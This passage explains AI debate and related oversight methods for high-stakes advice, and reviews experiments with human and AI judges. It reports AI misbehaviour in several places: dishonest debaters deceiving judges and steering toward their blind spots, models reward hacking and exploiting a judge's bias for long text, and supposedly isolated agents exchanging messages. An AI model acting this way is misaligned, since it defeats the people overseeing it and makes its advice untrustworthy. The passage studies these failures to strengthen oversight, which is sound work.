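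2. Give every adviser the same evidence and the same neutrally worded question, with no hint of what the minister prefers. If the advisers see different documents, staff cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the reasoning or from the documents. A shared file can also mislead everyone at once, for instance if it contains a forged laboratory report, so staff should check the most important documents at their source.

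3. Get the answers separately and at the same time, and seal them until all have arrived. People need this precaution too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that human forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had merely received the same training shared no extra errors. AI advisers should run on separate computers with no connection between them, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

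4. Have a human team answer the question with weaker tools that it understands well, such as a standard epidemic model whose equations anyone on the team can inspect. The team must not consult a leading AI model, or it may pick up the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open models, so weaker tools may well fail in different places. But the small models improved the vote only slightly. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent on their own. The minister should therefore treat the human team's disagreement as a reason to investigate, and not give the team an equal vote. If the question is so hard that the team does no better than guessing, its agreement adds nothing.

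5. When the answers differ, find the claim that divides them. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of sustained human spread at 20 per cent and another at 8 per cent. Staff ask both for conditional estimates, and both say that the risk is 36 per cent if the virus can pass between ferrets through the air and 4 per cent if it cannot. The first adviser thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it can, and the second thinks the chance is one in eight. These figures account for the whole disagreement:

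0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 4 = 20 per cent

0.125 × 36 + 0.875 × 4 = 8 per cent

Averaging the two forecasts would give the minister 14 per cent, an estimate that neither adviser supports. A laboratory can instead test the virus in ferrets within weeks, and both advisers have already committed to how they would interpret the result.

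## How debate between two AI systems is meant to work

The two advisers that put the risk of human spread at 20 and 8 per cent turned out to disagree about one point, which a laboratory could test. Debate is a procedure for finding such a point by making two AI systems compete to convince a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI.

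The rules are short:

1. Both systems see the question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that told her the most useful true things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss.

In training, the winner of each debate earns a reward, which is meant to teach both systems over many debates that honest arguments win. A trained system can then answer without a debate, but a leader could also stage one over a single piece of advice. Both systems are allowed to give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but researchers often assign one of them the wrong answer to see whether it can win.

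### One claim from the vaccine case

The vaccine advice included the claim that nine of the farm workers' samples carry a worrying mutation. The minister cannot read a gene sequence. Suppose she has two equally capable systems debate the claim, with one as proposer and the other as critic:

1. The proposer says nine and lists the nine sample numbers. The critic says eight.
2. The critic picks out sample 14. It says the laboratory filed a sequence from a chicken under that number.
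3. The proposer replies that the laboratory corrected this mix-up on 3 May.
4. The critic answers that the correction covered only samples from northern farms, and that sample 14 came from the south.
5. The proposer says it came from the north.

The dispute is now about where one worker gave a sample, and a clerk can look that up on the clinic's form.

The minister might have sided with the critic after its first objection and with the proposer after its first reply. Irving and colleagues therefore have the debate continue, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side has nothing left to say that it thinks would change her mind.

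If the form shows north, the proposer wins, even though the minister has checked only one of the nine samples. She has some reason to trust the other eight, because the critic was trying to win and would have attacked a weaker entry if it had found one. Random checks are much less efficient. If one of 400 facts is false, a random sample of 60 has a 15 per cent chance of including it, while a critic that has found the false fact can point the judge straight to it.

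### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues illustrate this method with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. The right answer is 78,498, but the proposer says 78,500. It must then say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether one number is prime, and the judge checks it. If the proposer had told the truth from the start, the critic would have had no way to win.

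Similar methods work for a large class of problems called PSPACE, which a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the question's length (for example, as its square or cube), however long the work takes. One example is finding the best move in a board game with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues showed that every problem in PSPACE has a judging procedure that takes only polynomial time and leads to the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. A judge with the same time limit who sees only one proposed solution and its supporting evidence, with no reply, can settle only the problems in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller.

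Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows the procedure without error. Real AI systems and ministers meet none of these conditions.

The judge may have very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate, meaning single ones and zeros, the judge must inspect. In their procedure, the proposer writes out the result of every step in a calculation and the critic gives the location of one faulty step. The judge reads the location, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with m steps, this takes at most

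log₂(m) + 3

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion. They also proved that if a debate can decide a problem efficiently at all, the judge never needs to inspect more than a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

For a minister, that would mean checking one step of an argument of almost any length. But this result also assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that each step is a simple logical operation with a definite right answer, which is true of few steps in an argument about influenza.

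### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The argument is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge could check, while the opponent needs to expose only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

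"AI safety via debate" reports a test of debate on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels instead, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

The liar had to name its false answer at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. A minister should therefore get both answers in writing before the argument begins. The debaters also could not fake a pixel. In the debate about sample 14, the clinic's form serves as evidence in the same way as the pixels, and it would be useless if either system could have altered it.

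The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater can tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they tend to make the same mistakes, and neither will point out an error that both make. Debate between copies should therefore protect a leader better against deception than against honest mistakes.

Irving and colleagues left open how debate should handle simulations that involve chance. Suppose the proposer supports its warning with a simulation of a ten-week outbreak. Each week's growth looks plausible, so the critic cannot point to a faulty week. But if each week had only a one in five chance of going that badly, the chance of all ten doing so is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The critic could present another plausible simulation in which the outbreak dies out, but a dishonest critic could do the same to discredit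 a fair simulation.

### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains an error that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

Suppose the proposer claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. It divides all the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both systems know that one of the ranges must contain a factor. But the test does not identify the factors, and finding the right range could take any computer too long to be practical. The critic has to pick a range, so it will almost certainly pick a wrong one and lose. An error among the thousands of assumptions in an epidemic model could be hard to find in the same way.

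*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes debates in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the advantage of narrowing the debate to one claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate step by step but changes the critic's job. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the end, a human judges one small claim. The prover gets a larger reward the further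 off the estimator's probability was, but loses if it got the direction wrong.

Suppose the prover offers four claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator says that the argument as a whole fails and that each claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. The prover picks a claim and bets that 75 per cent is too low. If a human then checks the claim, the prover gains 0.25 when it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average it gets

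0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

so an error that it cannot locate itself earns it nothing. If all four claims were true and the prover knew it, the same bet would earn 0.25 every time, until the estimator learned to give higher probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computing power. An honest prover also wins if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the argument's parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number and smaller is better.

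Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support the drug. For a chain of 20 steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, because one wrong step breaks it. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, that is 4³ = 64 for the first argument and 20³ = 8,000 for the second.

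The method rejects true arguments that the prover cannot put in a stable form, even when both systems identify them as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new method for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as much policy advice does. Their proof also allows the estimator about eight times as much computing power for each extra claim at a level, so the prover can offer only a few claims at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, but a minister may face only one decision of this kind.

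The mathematics is also recent. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. Researchers do not yet know how best to use the method to train language models.

### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Even a rare mistake by the judge can be dangerous, because the debaters choose which claim reaches her. Suppose the minister judges 99 out of 100 small claims correctly, but confuses the chance that an infected person tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive is infected. This would seldom matter if claims reached her at random, but a dishonest debater that knew of the weakness would steer the dispute towards a test result whenever it could.

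According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that varied juries might reduce the risk. Human judges do seem vulnerable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 written responses.

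As with second opinions, a jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If 15 judges each misjudged 10 per cent of claims, independently of one another, their majority would misjudge only about one claim in 30,000. A dishonest debater could then steer the debate towards far fewer claims that the jury would misjudge.

Tests with AI judges suggest that real juries gain far less. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent, and the best single judge scored 89.55 per cent.

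Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a false belief about a debate's general topic and others a true one, then had panels of these judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When most members of a panel of identical models shared the false belief, a majority vote preserved it, and going from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Mixing different models in a panel did help. When panels of seven discussed a debate after reading it, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in the mixed panels and fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in the panels of identical models, though that drop could be due to chance. Requiring identical models to reach a consensus reduced accuracy more, from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent in panels of three.

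The mixed panels combined different models with different assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The varied jury is also meant to guard against debaters who search for judges' weak spots, but the debaters in this experiment argued for fixed claims and did not search for them.

### Training by debate, with AI judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive for the number of debates that training requires, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. This risks reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

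In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions as proposer and attacked them as critic. A smaller model, which stayed fixed during training, decided who won. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

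When the model was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the model's accuracy held up. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers themselves. The gain of two points is small, but the stability is valuable because policy questions have no answer key, so a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

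The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Because the judge was biased towards longer text, the critic wrote much longer critiques in early runs without a word limit and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

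A word limit deals with one weakness, which the researchers could see because they could check the judge's decisions against the right answers. If a critic found a subtler weakness while training on policy questions, the developer might never notice.

Debate also gives mixed results when researchers use it only to help a judge, without training the debaters. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both on programming problems and logic puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, and made no difference for the other two. Carro and colleagues found an even wider spread on factual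 questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Human judges in the same study benefited from debate.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single critique would have worked about as well with less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a debate. A ministry could give its critic and judge a few hundred problems with known answers, and read some of the judge's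 explanations to see whether it had checked the objections.

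## What experiments with human judges have found

A minister who stages a debate has to judge it herself or appoint people who will. Whether the debate helps depends on how often people side with the honest debater, which a few experiments have measured.

The experimenters use questions whose answers they know and the judges do not. They give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one, then count how often the judge picks correctly. Most also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant defends one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 50 per cent of questions.

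Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges for their opinions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues, who also tested AI judges, asked 507 people about unfamiliar science. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI system and told them it was usually right.

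| Study | Judges | Questions | Correct without help | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, who also took turns as debaters | Stories hidden from the judge | About 50%, by guessing | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | The same pool | Stories hidden from the judge | About 50%, by guessing | 78% | 80% |
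| Khan and colleagues | 21 paid annotators | Stories hidden from the judge | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, half of them sceptics | Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% before debate, 61.4% before consultancy | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | Unfamiliar science | 41.3% before debate, 51.3% before consultancy | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people | Law, medicine and an invented language | 55% | 73%, after arguments for both answers | 69%, with the AI system alone |

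The last row is only loosely comparable with the others. The judges in that experiment read one short argument for each answer instead of a full debate, and the AI system they consulted answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

### Stories the judge could not read

The first results were discouraging. In two 2022 papers, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues describe these debates as short and conducted without full access to the information.

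Michael and colleagues used hard questions from the same collection, about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could reveal short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right after 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers estimated that even someone with the whole story would score about 92.5 per cent, because a few questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

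Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to reveal it. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, at 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4, and revealed less of the story, at 3.5 per cent compared with 5.8 per cent.

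Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge loses 0.07 points for assigning 95 per cent probability to the right answer, 1 point for assigning 50 per cent, and 4.32 points for assigning 5 per cent. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. The consultancy judges were right three times in four, but they would have scored better by saying 50 per cent at the start and stopping there. The penalty accounts for up to about 0.2 points of their average loss, and much of the rest came from confident mistakes.

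Judges also made avoidable mistakes in debates. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could answer. In 38 per cent, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 46 per cent the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Some debates had more than one of these problems. A rule requiring one more round after any change of mind would prevent some of the early stopping.

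When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, apparently mainly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. This made consultancy look safe, but a stronger system might deceive people better. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes.

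Khan and colleagues improved AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. With these debaters, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for consultancy and 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

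They also varied how persuasive the systems were, using AI judges because the test needed so many debates. The judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If the same holds for people, the case for having an opponent gets stronger as AI systems improve. But every debater could back its claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

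### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Ministers often have an opinion to defend, unlike people asked about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman and colleagues therefore screened 650 candidates and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a level of confidence, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. GPT-4o could cite relevant scientific sources. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

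| Judges' views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics, if anything, more accurate. That difference is uncertain, because a test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

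An unopposed consultant often persuaded judges, even when it was wrong. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial right answer, the judge abandoned that answer in 51 per cent of sessions. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 per cent of judges switched. Across all the consultancies, judges sided with the consultant about 84 per cent of the time when it was right and about 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

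*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment on conversations with a single language model, supports the same conclusion. When people started out unsure, models arguing for falsehoods were as persuasive as models arguing for truths. Models arguing for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive with people who were already confident of the truth. But 45 per cent of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who knew the truth.

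Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, though it remained poor. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, so judges who heard only one side did worse than that baseline, and judges who heard both sides did slightly better. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80 per cent sure.

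### Unfamiliar science, with no hidden text

Carro and colleagues ran debates in which neither debater had a text that the judge lacked, and no software checked quotations. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. For supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, one true statement was that the United States banned it, and the false one was that the government had funded early research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, and each judge read one debate.

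Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a significant improvement. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which slipped from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among its 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates what debate can do, because part of it came from the group's low starting score. The group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so most people had the wrong answer and could only improve by switching. If 23 people picked at random had switched answers, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right one. The actual number was 19, so the debates did help.

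Two more groups in the experiment read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and their first answers after the debate provide a check on the result. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other, but neither rise was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. This rise of roughly ten points is a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate than the 16 points from the first group alone.

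Several other results were also too uncertain to rely on:

- People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, and people with a true one from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change was significant on its own.
- In a separate group, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is compatible with guessing.
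- People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the others, but this could be chance.

Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. When small groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. When one person discussed the debate with two AI systems, accuracy rose by about 3 points, but the rise was not statistically significant.

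Simulated voting did better. The researchers sorted 216 people who had answered alone into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. The researchers then weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 could outvote two with 40. This raised the figure after the debate to 65.3 per cent, the best result in the experiment. The gain from before to after the debate was significant under both methods, but after the debate weighted voting was right in only two more groups than ordinary voting.

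Most of the voting groups' improvement came from the debate itself. In a pool of judges that largely overlaps with theirs, 61.3 per cent of individual answers after a debate were right. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right

0.613³ + 3 × 0.613² × 0.387 = 67 per cent

of the time. The actual 62.5 per cent is hardly better than a single judge. Judges who have read the same debate may well have been misled by the same argument, though 72 groups are too few to be sure.

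Confidence was more useful as a filter. When the researchers kept only judgements made with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 per cent. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 per cent and left just over a quarter of the judgements. The same filter worked much better when Khan and colleagues tested judges who could rely on quotations from a hidden text. Judgements with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 94 per cent of the time and made up 65 per cent of the total. Even in that setting, the most confident judges can be too sure of themselves. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who claimed at least 95 per cent confidence were right 88 per cent of the time.

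### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline to compare debate against, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A useful adviser chooses its own answer and is usually right, so the simplest policy is to believe it every time. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than that.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an early OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and the researchers told them it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". When asked directly, the model had been right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both answers.

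People were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Those who had read both sides scored 73 per cent and those who had read only one side scored 69 per cent, but the tests showed no overall benefit from reading both. People who read both sides did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where a leader most needs help, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Their stated probabilities were less accurate than the other group's, probably because people who read only one side put more trust in the model, which was right three times in four.

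The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave a different answer this time. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. That is encouraging, but an adviser that was competent at deceiving people would avoid contradicting itself.

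The second study gave people far more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and half also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as people with it were right on 73 per cent of questions and people without it on 74 per cent. A separate group of ten people who had no AI help also scored 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than anyone in the group of 106.

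People who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, although the research should have exposed some of the errors. This was true even of those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of a conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. The leader who checked four favourable facts and found them all accurate made a similar mistake.

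In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which debate or any similar method, with human judges, had outperformed a modern AI adviser that chose its own answer. This is hard to do when the adviser is already accurate. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100, and a judge who watches a debate picks the right side 88 per cent of the time, whichever side that is. If she always follows her own verdict, she corrects about 9 of the adviser's 10 errors but rejects about 11 of its 90 right answers, so she ends up with slightly fewer right answers than if she had accepted all of the adviser's answers without a debate.

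She can do better by combining the two. The adviser's record puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is right. If she then finds against it in a debate, the odds become

9 × (0.12 / 0.88) = 1.2 to 1

so the adviser is still about 55 per cent likely to be right. If she finds in its favour, the probability rises to about 98.5 per cent. The debate is therefore informative even when the judge is less accurate than the adviser, because it sorts the adviser's answers into a large group that is nearly always right and a small group that is close to a toss-up.

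### Why the results differ

After debate, people were right 84 to 88 per cent of the time when human or well-optimised AI debaters could quote from a story the judges could not see, 70 per cent on COVID-19 and about 59 per cent on unfamiliar science. The most likely explanation is that the quality of the evidence reaching the judges differed. A judge can learn a great deal about an unread story from genuine quotations, but a judge who reads two copies of Claude disagreeing about American aviation policy learns only what each claims and has to decide which sounds more plausible. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps AI judges most when it supplies information they lack and least when it has to overturn a belief.

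The size of the skill gap between debaters and judge may matter too, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. In the story experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge but did not necessarily reason better. Carro and colleagues used debaters that were probably more capable overall than their human judges. They think debate may work best when the gap is moderate, since a judge who is almost as good as the debaters has little to gain and a much weaker one cannot follow the argument. They did not vary the gap deliberately, and they call this interpretation tentative. None of the experiments tested superhuman advice, because in each one a well-informed person could have worked out the answer.

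Strong opinions seem to reduce the benefit of debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with low confidence were right 76.7 per cent of the time after debate and 56.4 per cent after consultancy. For judges who began with high confidence, the figures were 70.7 and 63.4 per cent.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a judge's verdict, the judge's final accuracy matters more than how much debate improved it. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points in the study by Khan and colleagues, 16 in the one by Carro and colleagues, and 7 in the one by Rahman and colleagues. But Carro's judges started 22 points behind Rahman's, so they still finished about 13 points behind despite their larger gain.

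The dishonest debaters could probably have been better. Developers had trained the AI models to be honest and helpful before the researchers told them to defend falsehoods. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the human debaters, though experienced in arguing assigned positions, may have missed strategies for deceiving a judge or given up too easily. They think researchers may not find out whether such strategies exist until AI systems are trained hard to win debates.

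## Using debate for a policy decision

In every experiment with human judges, the researchers knew the right answer and gave the judges two answers to choose from. When a minister decides whether to spend $3 billion on vaccine, nobody knows the right answer and her options aren't limited to two. Most of the differences between her position and the judges' make debate less reliable for her.

### How a government decision differs

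Judges do best when a single piece of evidence, such as a passage in a story, settles the question. No such evidence exists for a forecast, because the event has not happened yet. Forecasts also suit yes-or-no debates poorly. If the true chance of sustained human spread is 20 per cent, the debater who says the virus will not spread has the better case, but the minister already thought that spread was unlikely. She would learn more from a debate about whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent, although seeing whether the virus spreads would not prove which debater was right.

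Governments also have more than two options. Suppose the minister has eight and narrows them down through knockout debates between pairs. If the best option has a 70 per cent chance of winning each debate, it survives all three rounds only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³).

Part of the decision is about values. If the debaters argue over whether preventing influenza matters more than shortening hospital waiting lists, there is no right answer for a judge to find. The more persuasive system may win, and the minister will have handed over a choice that voters expect her to make.

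A minister who has publicly promised the vaccine should probably let other people judge the debate, because the minister has something to lose by changing their mind and paid strangers don't. The nearest evidence comes from judges with firm opinions about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues found that when these judges began with a wrong answer, debate corrected them 61.5 per cent of the time if they had little confidence in it and 33.3 per cent of the time if they were confident. Recchia and colleagues note that experiments of this kind have rarely studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

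It is less clear how well debate works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but software had checked every quotation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) gives a less hopeful estimate, based on games between AI systems with no human judges. It measures capability with Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, and assumes that each system that passes oversight then helps to oversee a stronger one. With a rating gap of 400 between the overseer and the stronger system, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time. In chess, the stronger player would expect to take about 91 per cent of the points at that gap. The success rate was lower against even stronger systems.

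A government has one advantage over the judges in the COVID-19 experiment, who spent about 11 minutes on each session. A ministry can spend weeks on a question and send someone to the farm.

### Tests on forecasts, policy and law

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge AI systems arguing opposite sides of a forecast or a policy choice. The closest study on law is the first by Recchia and colleagues, which included questions about contracts and evidence, but those had known answers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper, reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight methods in production, so a government would have no established practice to copy.

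*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested cooperative discussion between AI forecasters, without assigned sides or a human judge. Groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's reasoning and then forecast again. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6 to 61.8 per cent. Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve. The improvement in the mixed groups was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.017), but it was one of four comparisons and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

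In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that copies of a single model can benefit from discussion. For each of 375 Polymarket questions, they gave three copies the same half of the available documents and divided the other half among them. The copies then exchanged reasons. Their Brier score was 0.178, 12 to 18 per cent better than the strongest rival methods. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when all three copies had the same documents.

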